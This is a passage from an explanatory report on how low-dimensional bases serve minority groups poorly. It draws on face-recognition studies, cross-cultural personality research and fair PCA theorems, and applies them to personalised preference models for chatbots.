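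Haque and Cottrell also found that new minority faces lay further from the centre of the space of weights than majority faces did, so they stood out more, even though the program was worse at telling them apart. This is because the centre is the average of the training faces, which were mostly of the other race. A basis can thus make it easy to see that someone belongs to a minority while losing what distinguishes that person from others in the minority.

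How much this matters depends on the task. In *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* (2015), several computer models, some using PCA, classified faces as male or female. Only one model showed an other-race effect, and it was marginal. Two others did better on Chinese than on Caucasian faces. A basis may still separate women from men even if it loses much of what distinguishes one woman from another.

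Missing information can also be hard to notice. The Psychonomic Society's *The case of the missing information* describes an experiment in which Shoura, Walther and Nestor (2025) had people judge whether two faces were the same. The researchers used the answers to generate versions of the faces that contained only the information these people had used. These versions were indistinguishable from the originals, yet they lacked some of what sets individuals of another race apart. If preferences work the same way, raters from the majority would be poor judges of whether a basis has captured what a minority wants.

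Working face-recognition systems have shown a similar pattern. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2010), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one system and five from East Asia into another. At the strict settings that most security uses require, the Western system was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian system on East Asian faces. On a more general test, both systems did better on Caucasian faces, which made up most of the database.

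Deep neural networks have since replaced eigenfaces and are far more accurate, but the gaps between groups remain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how often an algorithm mistakes two people for one. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, gives results for one recent algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. With the same threshold for everyone, it confused about one in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, one in 1,600 from Vietnam and one in 1,550 from Ghana. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, such gaps occur even with good photographs, and one possible cause is that a group was under-represented in the training data. In a 2019 NIST report, a number of algorithms developed in China did not have the usual disadvantage for East Asian faces, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because NIST does not examine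 how developers train their algorithms. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the gaps persisted in the latest results. Mistaken matches had led to at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

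### From faces to preferences

Preferences can be modelled with the same weighted sum as face images, so a preference basis will also reflect the sample it was derived from. Suppose a developer derives two dimensions, length and humour, from raters who rarely disagree about anything else. Two new raters care about neither, but one wants a source for every claim and the other finds sources distracting. Both get weights near zero, so the system predicts the same choices for both, although they want opposite things. Asking them more questions could only refine their weights on length and humour, so the developer would have to add a dimension to capture the difference.

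The five minority faces that came out almost perfectly show why testing a system only on its training data can be misleading. A developer who checked the predictions only for raters in that data might find no disadvantage for a minority, even if the system served the minority's other members badly. Higashi's tests on new raters avoid this mistake, but a developer would also need separate results for each group.

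Developers could also adapt the distance from face space. They would fit a new rater's weights to some of their choices and see how well the weights predict the rest. Poor predictions would suggest that the person wants something the basis leaves out, but could also mean that they clicked at random. Asking some questions twice would help separate the two cases, because a rater with unusual but stable tastes would mostly repeat their answers.

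Even then, the test would be less reliable for preferences than for faces. A photograph records the brightness of every pixel, including details that the basis can't reproduce, so anyone can compare the reconstruction with the original and see what is missing. For a preference, developers have only a rater's choices between the answers on offer. If none of the answers in the example had contained sources, the two raters would have had no reason to choose differently. The basis could then have predicted their choices as well as anyone's, and the test would not have revealed a problem.

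## Questionnaire studies of personality

Like preference data, personality questionnaires can reveal only the differences that their questions cover. But psychologists have tested personality traits on people from more than a hundred countries, which nobody has done for the 21 preference categories. The results show how much a list of traits depends on the questions, the method and the people who answer.

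### From words to traits

Most trait models began with the dictionary, because psychologists reasoned that if a difference between people matters in everyday life, the language probably has a word for it. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed almost 18,000 English words that describe people. Later researchers shortened such lists and had people rate themselves or someone else on each word, or on short statements such as "I am the life of the party".

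Researchers then calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates. People who call themselves talkative usually also call themselves outgoing, but this reveals little about whether they are organised. Factor analysis explains such patterns with a few factors. The best-known set, the Big Five, consists of extraversion (sociable and energetic), agreeableness (kind and cooperative), conscientiousness (organised and hard-working), neuroticism (prone to worry and low moods) and openness (curious and imaginative).

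Researchers have to choose the directions of the factors before naming the factors, and the data don't determine this choice. The table shows invented loadings for four items before and after a 45-degree rotation of the factors.

| Item | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, turned | Factor 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Outgoing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Organised | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
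| Thorough | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The correlation that the factors imply between two items is the product of the items' loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For "talkative" and "outgoing", the original loadings give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64. The turned loadings give 0.32 + 0.32, which is also 0.64. For "talkative" and "organised", both versions give zero. The two solutions fit any set of answers equally well, but they describe people differently. The original factors are sociability and orderliness. After the turn, the first factor mixes both qualities, and the second contrasts orderly people with sociable ones.

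Researchers usually rotate the factors so that each item loads strongly on one and weakly on the others, because such factors are easy to name. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't show that people have a separate trait for each factor.

### Five factors, six or two

Unlike rotation, the number of factors changes what a basis can express. One common rule is to keep every factor that explains more variance than a single item. Another is to plot the factors by size and look for a sharp drop. According to *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence*, there are no strict rules, and intuition and experience still play an important part.

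The rules can disagree widely. *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2013) tested a theory that predicted five factors, using questionnaires from an indigenous people in Bolivia. The first rule gave 11 factors, while the second gave one for people's descriptions of themselves and two for their descriptions of their spouses.

HEXACO, the main rival to the Big Five, is named after its six factors: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The new factor, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness and freedom from greed. With five factors, much of honesty falls under agreeableness, so a patient person who cheats and an honest person who is stubborn could get the same middling score on it, whereas HEXACO separates them by scoring honesty-humility on its own. HEXACO also places anger at the low end of agreeableness,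 while the Big Five place it mostly under neuroticism.

Other researchers have found fewer factors. *Personality traits across countries*, which mainly argues that personality is similar everywhere, cites studies in which only three factors replicated. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality*, analysed Big Five questionnaires from 1,336,840 people. In the main data set, they repeatedly split the people into five parts and checked whether the same factors emerged. The two- and five-factor solutions were highly stable, even when no country appeared in both the training and the test data. The three- and four-factor solutions were less stable.

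In the two-factor solution, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness merge into "social adaptation", while neuroticism joins the imaginative side of openness in "spontaneous mentation". An older two-factor model groups the traits differently, combining extraversion with openness, and agreeableness with conscientiousness and emotional stability. Zhuang and colleagues allowed only positive loadings, so neuroticism could not appear as the negative end of social adaptation. The stability of the five-factor solution is less surprising, because the questionnaire items were written to measure five traits.

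A better way to choose would be to compare how well the models predict what people do. According to *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022), research that links personality to life outcomes almost never makes this comparison. The popularity of the Big Five is therefore weak evidence that five is the right number of factors.

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which Vodrahalli and colleagues also cite, is a much weaker precedent. Isabel Briggs Myers and her mother, Katharine Briggs, took three of its four scales from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types and added the fourth themselves, rather than deriving the scales from correlations between answers. The test then splits each scale in the middle and gives people one of two letters, although many people score close to the split. Two people a point apart can therefore get opposite letters, even though people much further apart can share one. If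 each letter independently has an 85% chance of staying the same on a second test, all four will stay the same only 52% of the time.

The MMPI, the other precedent, was designed to help with diagnosis. Its questions were selected because psychiatric patients answered them differently from other people, not to find the few dimensions along which most people vary, so its usefulness is no evidence that such dimensions exist.

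### When equal scores mean the same thing

Finding five factors in two countries doesn't establish that people's scores are comparable. To test this, psychologists use a version of the factor equation that includes intercepts:

$$x = \tau + \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

The symbols mean what they did before, except that a person's position on the factors is now η instead of f. The intercepts, τ, are the answers to expect from someone whose position on every factor is zero. Researchers fit the equation in several groups and test how much of it can be the same for all of them. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, explain the levels of this test, of which three are the most important:

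| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the groups have broadly the same traits |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How a trait relates to something else, such as income |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average scores |

Suppose people rate their own helpfulness from 1 to 5. In one country, the expected answer is 3 + 0.8η, where η is the person's agreeableness. In another it is 3.5 + 0.8η, because good manners require everybody to be generous. Two equally agreeable people, both with η = 1, then have expected answers of 3.8 and 4.3. A researcher can still compare how agreeableness relates to earnings in the two countries, because the loading (0.8) is the same. But comparing the average answers would make the second country look more agreeable than it is. If the loading in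 the second country were only 0.2, the item would hardly measure agreeableness there, and even the comparison involving earnings would be unreliable.

Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. The NEO Personality Inventory, a long Big Five questionnaire, had one of the best results. In a study of 23 cultures, four of its five traits reached the scalar level, but openness reached only the configural level. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a test of a short questionnaire in large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries. The questionnaire achieved acceptable metric invariance but not full scalar invariance, and its scores were more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement.

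Researchers can improve invariance by selecting which items to keep. In one study that Sheppard and colleagues describe, an algorithm selected 15 items from a longer questionnaire and achieved scalar invariance across France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the United States. That makes averages comparable, but it loses information if the discarded items measured something that matters mostly in one country. A preference basis that keeps only what works everywhere could leave out local preferences in the same way.

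### Students in fifty cultures and villagers in Bolivia

The best-known evidence for universality comes from McCrae, Terracciano and colleagues (2005), in *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective*. College students in 50 cultures each used the NEO questionnaire to describe an adult or college-aged person they knew well, for a total of 11,985 people described. The American factors were clear in most cultures and recognisable in all.

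Researchers measure such similarity with a congruence coefficient. It is a cosine, like the measure O'Toole and colleagues used for faces, but it compares two lists of loadings. A value of 1 means the loadings have the same pattern, and psychologists often treat 0.90 as the minimum for a good match. Before the comparison, they rotate the new group's factors to match the American ones as closely as possible. This is legitimate because rotation doesn't affect how well the factors fit the data, but it makes the test easier to pass.

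Average congruence was at least 0.90 in 46 of the 50 cultures. The exceptions were India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria, and the lowest values were for openness in Botswana (0.53) and Nigeria (0.56). This is strong evidence that students in many countries describe people in similar terms, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because students did all the rating, even when they described someone older.

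Gurven and colleagues tested the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the lowlands of Bolivia and have little in common with college students. Only a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, and the study's participants had an average of 1.2 years of schooling. A bilingual Tsimane assistant read a translated Big Five questionnaire aloud to 632 adults from 28 villages, with drawings to help explain the five-point scale. The researchers dropped one item, "has an active imagination", because they found no wording that people understood consistently.

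Average congruence with an American sample was only 0.62. Gurven and colleagues then checked the likely objections. People with little schooling might not be used to such questions, might tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, might find it hard to judge themselves, or might be confused by reverse-scored items such as "is shy", where agreement lowers the extraversion score.

| Answers in the analysis | Average congruence |
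|---|---|
| All 632 self-descriptions | 0.62 |
| People with some schooling | 0.58 |
| People without schooling | 0.63 |
| Spanish speakers | 0.56 |
| After a correction for agreement bias | 0.60 |
| Without the reverse-scored items | 0.76 |
| Descriptions of 430 spouses | 0.56 |

Only removing the reverse-scored items made much difference, which suggests that the answering format explains part of the mismatch but not all of it. The comparison by schooling can't show what ten years of schooling would do, because even the Tsimane who had gone to school mostly had little education and lived much like their neighbours.

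Translation is harder to rule out. In the United States, "talkative" and "reserved" are at opposite ends of extraversion. Among the Tsimane, both loaded on the same factor in the same direction, at 0.63 and 0.64. Gurven and colleagues think that people understood "reserved" as not boasting, and add that the Tsimane admire those who speak confidently but modestly. The item is faulty as a measure of American extraversion, but the result may also show which qualities go together in a Tsimane village.

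Gurven and colleagues propose two factors, prosociality and industriousness, in place of the Big Five. Prosociality combines items from extraversion and agreeableness, and includes "original" from openness. Industriousness covers energy, perseverance and reliable work. The pair matches neither the two factors of Zhuang and colleagues nor those of the older model.

### Interviews and the internet

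Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, found similar problems on a much larger scale, which suggests that the Tsimane are not a rare exception. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They combined 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. They compared these with the answers of 198,356 people from 14 of the same countries who had taken a personality test on a website.

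On the same 15 items, average congruence with American data was 0.73 in the surveys and 0.90 on the website. In Ghana, the figures were 0.68 and 0.97. Every item loaded most strongly on its expected factor in only two of the 23 surveys that included all 15 items, but in ten of the 14 internet samples. Because results differed so much within the same country, national culture is unlikely to be the main explanation.

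Laajaj and colleagues corrected all these figures for agreement bias, so this bias can't be the whole explanation either. When the researchers assigned interviewers at random, the interviewer's identity explained 9% of the variation in trait scores in Kenya and 3% in Colombia. In a separate experiment with 330 Colombian farmers, answers on paper fitted the Big Five somewhat better than answers to an interviewer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

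About 81% of the website's users had a college education, compared with 25% of people in the main group of surveys. Surprisingly, congruence did not improve when Laajaj and colleagues kept only the college-educated survey respondents. They conclude that several causes work together, and that the Big Five may well be universal but hard to detect in such surveys.

The internet samples may also make the Big Five look more universal than they are. The website attracted people who wanted to learn about their personality and could do so in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. These people may resemble test-takers in other countries more than their own neighbours. Developers who recruit raters online could likewise find the same preference dimensions in fifty countries because they recruited similar people in each.

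Online samples don't always agree, however. Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations*, analysed the answers of 685,089 people to a 50-item Big Five test. Invariance across nations was poor, averaging 0.33 on an index where 1 means full invariance. Everyone answered online and in English, so interviewers and faulty translations can't explain the differences, although people's command of English could. Zhuang and colleagues found more stability, but they pooled many countries in each part of their data, so the peculiarities of single countries could average out.

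Durkee and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions varies with the kind of society. They estimated the variety of social and economic roles in each nation from its range of exports, the share of people living in cities, and its education, income and life expectancy. Where this variety was greater, the traits correlated less with one another and formed more dimensions. They argue that when most people make a living in the same way, nearly everyone benefits from the same combination of traits, whereas people in a large city can benefit from many different combinations. Wealthy, urban countries differ from others in many ways, so the explanation is still uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that the same number of dimensions can describe every population.

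Better translation solves only part of the problem. *Going Global* (Rammstedt, Roemer and colleagues, 2025) documents 39 versions of a 15-item questionnaire for an international survey of adults, covering 24 languages and 29 countries. Such care makes the versions more comparable but doesn't guarantee success. *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* reports that the structure of normal personality in Burkina Faso differed between regions and languages, even though highly qualified professionals had helped with the translation.

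Even a perfect translation can't add a dimension that the original questions leave out, so some psychologists have built questionnaires from local descriptions of people. Sheppard and colleagues describe a Chinese questionnaire with a factor called interpersonal relatedness, which covers saving face, avoiding open conflict and returning favours. A South African questionnaire draws on how people describe personality in 11 official languages. It has one factor for good ways of treating others and another for bad ways, but no separate factor for agreeableness. But local questions don't always reveal a new factor. When researchers added 15 Russian items to the NEO questionnaire, the existing factors accounted for them.

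### Factors and individual people

All these factors describe differences between people. The psychologists Peter Molenaar and Denny Borsboom have separately argued that such factors need not describe how any one person varies or what goes on inside that person. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But a single typist makes more mistakes when hurrying, and no amount of data comparing typists with one another can reveal this.

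In 1998, Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf tested whether the personality structure found across people also holds within each person, by having 22 people describe themselves on 90 consecutive days. Which moods and behaviours rose and fell together differed considerably from person to person, and often did not match the Big Five. The sample was small, and daily changes are not lasting traits, but the result shows that the structure can't simply be assumed to hold within individuals.

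Allport came to believe that the common traits found by factor analysis describe only an abstract average person, and the recent studies in *If Gordon Allport was right* support this view. Other psychologists are less pessimistic. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* distinguishes universality across cultures from universality across persons, and disputes the common belief that nobody can test whether the five factors hold within a person.

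The distinction matters when a system guesses a person's preferences from a few choices. Suppose raters who like long answers usually also like a formal tone. A basis with few dimensions may merge the two preferences into one. A new rater who keeps choosing long answers will then get formal ones, even if this person finds formality irritating.

A strong first factor is also easy to misread. In the Tsimane data, the first factor explained 20.8% of the variance before rotation and the second 5.2%. In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), including Gurven and von Rueden, reanalysed the data and identified one general factor of personality, which some psychologists interpret as social effectiveness. In the earlier study, however, the first two factors explained 13.2% and 9.8% after rotation, so much of the first factor's dominance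 depended on where the researchers had placed the axes.

Items can correlate strongly without sharing a single cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed for mental tests in 1916. If there are 100 small, independent causes of equal strength, and the answer to each question depends on 50 of them chosen at random, any two questions will share about 25 causes, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With four such questions, the first principal component would explain about 62.5% of the variance, although none of the 100 causes matters much by itself.

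In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation for why mental abilities are correlated. In their model, abilities start out independent, but growth in one promotes growth in others. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. The abilities become correlated without a common cause. The same could happen with personality traits if talkative people make more friends, and having friends makes them more cheerful and talkative.

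For chatbot answers, a strong first factor might look like a general taste for quality. It could also arise because raters who like one feature of an answer rate its other features generously, or because clearer answers also tend to be longer and more polite. The explanation matters because, if raters value only clarity, rewarding all three features would also teach the chatbot to be long-winded.

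### What a preference basis would have to pass

The Big Five have passed only some of the tests psychologists have set for them, so a preference basis needn't be perfect to be comparable to them. It would still need a similar record, starting with how its questions are chosen. Developers would have to ask people from many groups what they want from an answer, as the South African researchers did for personality, and then produce pairs of answers that differ in those ways.

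The next requirement is invariance. The factor equation carries over to a choice between answers A and B if the lead of A over B for person u in group g is

$$\tau_g(A,B) + w_u \cdot \left(\phi_g(A) - \phi_g(B)\right)$$

Here φ_g scores the answers on the shared dimensions as group g perceives them, and w_u holds the person's weights. The intercept τ_g(A,B) is the group's tendency to choose A for reasons that no dimension captures. If one group perceives a joke as humour and another perceives it as an insult, φ_g differs and the developer can't transfer the humour dimension between them. If only the intercepts differ, the dimension means the same thing in both groups, but the system will wrongly predict how often one of them chooses the joke. It may infer that the group dislikes humour when its members only dislike the subject of that joke.

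How much invariance a developer needs depends on the use. A system that fits separate dimensions for each group could work with very little. One that learns φ from Americans and fits only the weights for people in Ghana requires φ to work the same way in both countries. Claiming that one group wants more humour than another also requires equal intercepts, which personality questionnaires have rarely achieved across many cultures.

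Developers would also have to vary how they collect answers. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal a habit of choosing the first answer, which is roughly equivalent to agreement bias. Comparing volunteers with paid raters, and online raters with people interviewed in person, would show whether the dimensions describe a population or only the people who are easiest to recruit. Developers should also compare how well bases of different sizes predict the choices of people from countries that contributed no data to them, since even a stable basis may not be the most useful one.

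Finally, the same people would have to return on other days and with other kinds of questions. If someone's weights change completely between medical advice and poetry, a single list of weights doesn't describe that person, even if the basis describes the differences between people well on average.

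## Theorems on what a shared basis costs each group

Suppose 1,000 people answer two questions about what they want from a chatbot. A majority of 900 disagree only about question 1. Half of them answer it two points above the average and half two points below, and all of them give the average answer to question 2. The remaining 100 disagree only about question 2, again by two points in either direction. Each group has a variance of 4 on the question it disagrees about and 0 on the other.

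If the developer keeps a single dimension, PCA will choose question 1. This explains 90% of the variance and reproduces the majority's answers perfectly. But everyone in the minority gets a weight of zero, so the system can't distinguish between people with opposite views. The developer could also choose a different axis or add a dimension:

| Basis | Explained variance | Majority's regret | Minority's regret |
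|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (ordinary PCA) | 90% | 0 | 4 |
| An axis at 45 degrees | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 10% | 4 | 0 |
| Both questions | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show each group's reconstruction regret, which is the extra error caused by sharing the basis. The 45-degree axis treats the groups equally but represents neither well. Someone who is two points above average on either question appears to be one point above average on both. Adding a second dimension removes the conflict.

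### Error and regret

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, define a fair basis as the one that makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible:

$$\min_P \max_g \left( E_g(P) - E_g^* \right)$$

P is a shared basis with a fixed number of dimensions, and E_g(P) is its average squared error for members of group g. E_g* is the lowest average squared error any basis of that size could achieve for the group. Because the formula uses averages, a group of 100 people counts as much as a group of 900.

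Minimising the largest error would be simpler, but it can hurt one group for almost no benefit to another. Suppose group A has a variance of 10 on question 1 and 10.1 on question 2, while group B has a variance of 4 on question 1 and none on question 2. Keeping only question 1 leaves errors of 10.1 for A and 0 for B, while keeping only question 2 leaves errors of 10 and 4. A developer who minimises the largest error will therefore keep question 2, which reduces A's error by 0.1 but loses all of B's variance. Fair PCA stays close to question 1, because A's error is large under any single dimension and its regret from keeping question 1 is only 0.1.

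Some researchers compare errors anyway. Pelegrina, Brotto and colleagues (2020) measure unfairness by the squared difference between two groups' errors. By this measure, too, question 2 is the fairer choice for A and B, since it brings B's error closer to A's. Pelegrina and colleagues limit the problem by also minimising the total error, and they report fairer results with a very small increase in total error. Their method selects from the components that ordinary PCA finds, so in the example of the 1,000 people it could choose question 1 or question 2 but not the axis between them.

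Minimising the largest regret also works better than minimising the largest error when some groups' data are noisier than others'. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that minimising the largest regret gave nearly the same basis as it did without the noise, whereas minimising the largest error gave a worse one. Noise that is equal in all directions adds the same amount to a group's error under every basis, including its own best one, so it cancels out of the regret. This matters for preferences because some groups of raters may answer less consistently than others, for example if they work in a second language.

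A developer could avoid regret entirely by giving each group its own basis. Samadi and colleagues reject this because using different models for different populations raises legal and ethical concerns. Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019) add in *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis* that a small group may not provide enough data to learn its own basis.

### Women's faces in a common basis

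Samadi and colleagues found that ordinary PCA reproduces women's faces less accurately than men's in Labeled Faces in the Wild. They reduced the pictures to 42 by 42 pixels, and with 20 components the gap was up to 10% of the total error. The gap remained when they drew samples of 1,000 faces with men and women equally likely to be chosen, so the larger number of men in the collection can't fully explain it. Balancing the sample removed most of the disadvantage in one of the experiments on race, but it doesn't always work.

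A gap in error alone doesn't prove that the basis is unfair, because pictures of women may vary more, in hairstyle for example, and so be harder to reproduce with any 20 components. The regrets are more informative. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2020), reports that women's regret was about five to ten times men's. A basis of the same size could therefore have reproduced women's faces considerably more accurately. Fair PCA made the two regrets equal, at a level between the old ones, so it reproduced men's faces somewhat less accurately.

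### Equal regret for two groups

Samadi and colleagues proved that the best compromise between two groups always gives both the same regret. The key step in the proof is that the developer can keep reducing a group's error by turning the basis in small steps until it is the best one for that group. If a basis gave group A more regret than group B, a small enough turn could reduce A's regret while changing B's only slightly. B's regret would stay below A's and the largest regret would fall, so the original basis couldn't have been the best compromise.

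Finding the compromise is harder than ordinary PCA. Samadi and colleagues first let a direction be partly in the basis, with a share between 0 and 1, and require the shares to add up to d, the desired number of dimensions. This makes the problem convex, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck in a local optimum. The algorithm then simplifies the solution until at most two directions have fractional shares. Because the shares still add up to d, the result has either d whole directions or d − 1 whole directions and two partial ones. It therefore needs at most one extra dimension to match the best compromise with d dimensions.

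Tantipongpipat and colleagues later proved that two groups need no extra dimension. The calculation has also become much faster. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (2025) reports a new method that found 50 fair components for Labeled Faces in the Wild in 6.7 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the 2018 approach and 4.8 seconds for ordinary PCA.

### More than two groups

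With three groups, equal regret may be impossible. If the basis is a single axis on a plane, the developer can adjust only its angle, which is usually not enough to make three regrets equal. In an example from Tantipongpipat and colleagues, the best axis gives one group a regret of 0.34 and the other two 1.30 each. This is a problem for Kamani and colleagues, who call a basis fair only if all groups have the same regret. Their algorithm needs no extra dimensions, but it searches for a good trade-off, which may leave the regrets unequal.

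Tantipongpipat and colleagues also reduced the number of extra dimensions that guarantee a result at least as good as the best compromise with d dimensions. For k groups, the number fell from k − 1 to √(2k + ¼) − 3/2, rounded down:

| Groups | Extra dimensions, 2018 | Extra dimensions, improved result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 50 | 49 | 8 |

These are worst cases. When the researchers divided credit data on 30,000 people into four or six groups by education and gender, almost every solution had exactly the intended number of dimensions.

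A shared basis can thus accommodate many groups without growing much, although the guarantee covers only the largest regret, which may still be high. If the number of groups can grow without limit, computing the best basis is NP-hard even for one dimension, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

The best fair basis with six dimensions may not contain the best one with five. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, therefore build the basis one direction at a time, so a developer who adds a dimension can keep the existing ones, as in ordinary PCA.

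Minimising the largest regret is also only one way to weigh the groups against each other. Tantipongpipat and colleagues compare it with rules from welfare economics, counting the variance a basis captures for a group as that group's benefit. Ordinary PCA maximises the sum of the benefits. One alternative maximises the smallest benefit, and another maximises the product of all the benefits, which is zero if any group gets nothing. Both alternatives would choose a 45-degree axis for the 1,000 people.

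### The price of a little fairness

The 45-degree axis reduces explained variance from 90% to 50%, which many developers would find too expensive. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, study a compromise between total accuracy and fairness. They choose the basis that minimises

$$R(P) + \lambda B(P)$$

R is the average error over all groups, usually weighted by their size, and B is the largest regret of any group. λ sets how much weight fairness gets. With λ = 0 the result is ordinary PCA, and with a very large λ it approaches the fair PCA of Samadi and colleagues.

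The main result is that making the basis slightly fairer usually adds almost nothing to the total error. For small λ, the largest regret falls roughly in proportion to λ, but the total error rises only in proportion to λ². Ordinary PCA already minimises the total error, which is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small step away from PCA barely changes it. The worst-off group's regret is usually not flat there, so the same step can reduce it noticeably.

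One of their examples has two equally weighted groups and two questions. People who score high on one question tend to score high on the other in one group, and low in the other group. For a basis with one dimension, their formulas give these values:

| λ | Regret of the worse-off group | Regret of the other group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 1.507 |
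| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.525 |

Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the reduction in the larger regret, from 13% to 26%, and roughly quadruples the increase in the average error, from 0.4% to 1.7%. Most of the improvement comes from making the other group worse off, which the average error does not show.

The same thing happened with real data. Xu and colleagues used daily activity records from wrist monitors worn by 6,055 Americans in four age groups. Each record had 288 numbers, one for every five minutes of the day, and they reduced these to two dimensions. They fitted the basis to a random 80% of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times. With λ = 0.1, the largest regret fell by a median of 18.5%, while the total error rose by 0.053%.

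The regret of children and teenagers, which was the largest under ordinary PCA, fell from 291 to 237. Regret rose for all three adult groups, and for people aged 40 to 64 it rose by more than a quarter, from 85 to 108. The total error hardly changed because the youngest group's gain nearly cancelled the other three groups' losses. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much priority the worst-served group should get, which can't be determined from the total error.

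### When a little fairness does nothing

The example of the 1,000 people is an exception to the main result. If the developer turns the axis away from question 1 by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the average error rises by 3.2 sin²θ and the minority's regret falls by 4 sin²θ. Both changes are very small when θ is small, so a slight turn barely helps the minority and barely raises the average error. Turning the axis is worthwhile only if 4λ exceeds 3.2, which means λ must be above 0.8. Below that value, ordinary PCA remains the best choice and the minority gets nothing, while above it the best axis jumps to 45 degrees. It goes no further because the majority would have the larger regret beyond that angle.

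Xu and colleagues prove that such a plateau occurs when the worst-off groups' data, suitably averaged, show no correlation between the dimensions PCA keeps and those it drops. In the example, members of the minority do not differ from one another on question 1 at all. Real groups will seldom be so neatly separated, but if their disagreements hardly overlap, a small λ will achieve little.

The example also shows the limits of a popular remedy, which is to give an under-represented group more weight. Xu and colleagues prove that their method is usually equivalent to ordinary PCA with adjusted group weights:

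$$w_g = \frac{q_g + \lambda \alpha_g}{1 + \lambda}$$

Here q_g is the group's original weight. The numbers α_g add up to 1, and only groups with the largest regret can have an α above zero. With λ = 0.5, the minority's weight rises from 10% to 40%, but PCA still selects question 1 because the majority has the other 60%. At λ = 0.8 the weights are equal, so the reweighted data vary by the same amount in every direction and PCA ranks all axes equally.

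The equivalence fails at this point because it requires a clear gap in variance between the last direction that PCA keeps and the first that it drops. A developer who relied on reweighting alone would serve only the majority when the minority's weight was below 50%, and only the minority when it was above 50%. At exactly 50%, the group served would depend on chance variation in the sample. To find the compromise, the developer has to minimise the regret directly.

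### Naming the groups

To calculate a group's regret, the developer must first decide who belongs to the group. Suppose the developer compares people under 40 with people over 40, and each age group contains the same nine-to-one mix. Question 1 is then the best single dimension for both age groups, so both have zero regret. The 100 people who disagree about question 2 still get weights of zero, but comparing the age groups will not reveal this.

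Treating every person as a separate group would avoid the choice, but it would change what regret means. One dimension is always enough to reproduce a single person's answers, so everyone's regret would equal their raw error, and people with unusually varied tastes would dominate the result. For 10,000 people, the guarantee would also allow up to 139 extra dimensions, which is too many for a small basis.

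Small groups are a problem even if the developer knows who is in them. When a group's sample is small, the group's own best basis partly fits noise, which makes its regret look larger than it is. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with 200 measurements per person and groups of 100 to 300 people, a λ of 0.5 reduced the largest regret by 25.5%. With three times as many people, the reduction was 39.3% and the increase in total error was about 40% smaller.

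The results also depend on how the developer subtracts averages. Xu and colleagues subtracted each age group's own average, so their regrets reflect only differences within groups. If everyone in a minority disliked jokes to the same degree, subtracting the group's average would leave no variation to preserve. The system would then predict the wrong answers for all of them unless it stored that average and a record of who belongs to the group.

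### From reconstruction to preferences and influence

The theorems assume that the developer has a complete table of numbers, rebuilds each row as a weighted sum and measures the squared error. Systems that learn from choices between answers have to estimate φ and the weights together, from a few choices per person, and measure how well they predict those choices. A developer could still calculate a form of regret by comparing a group's prediction error under the shared φ with its error under a φ trained for that group. But the proofs about equal regret and the number of extra dimensions don't automatically apply to these systems, so fairness methods for personalised rewards need their own tests.

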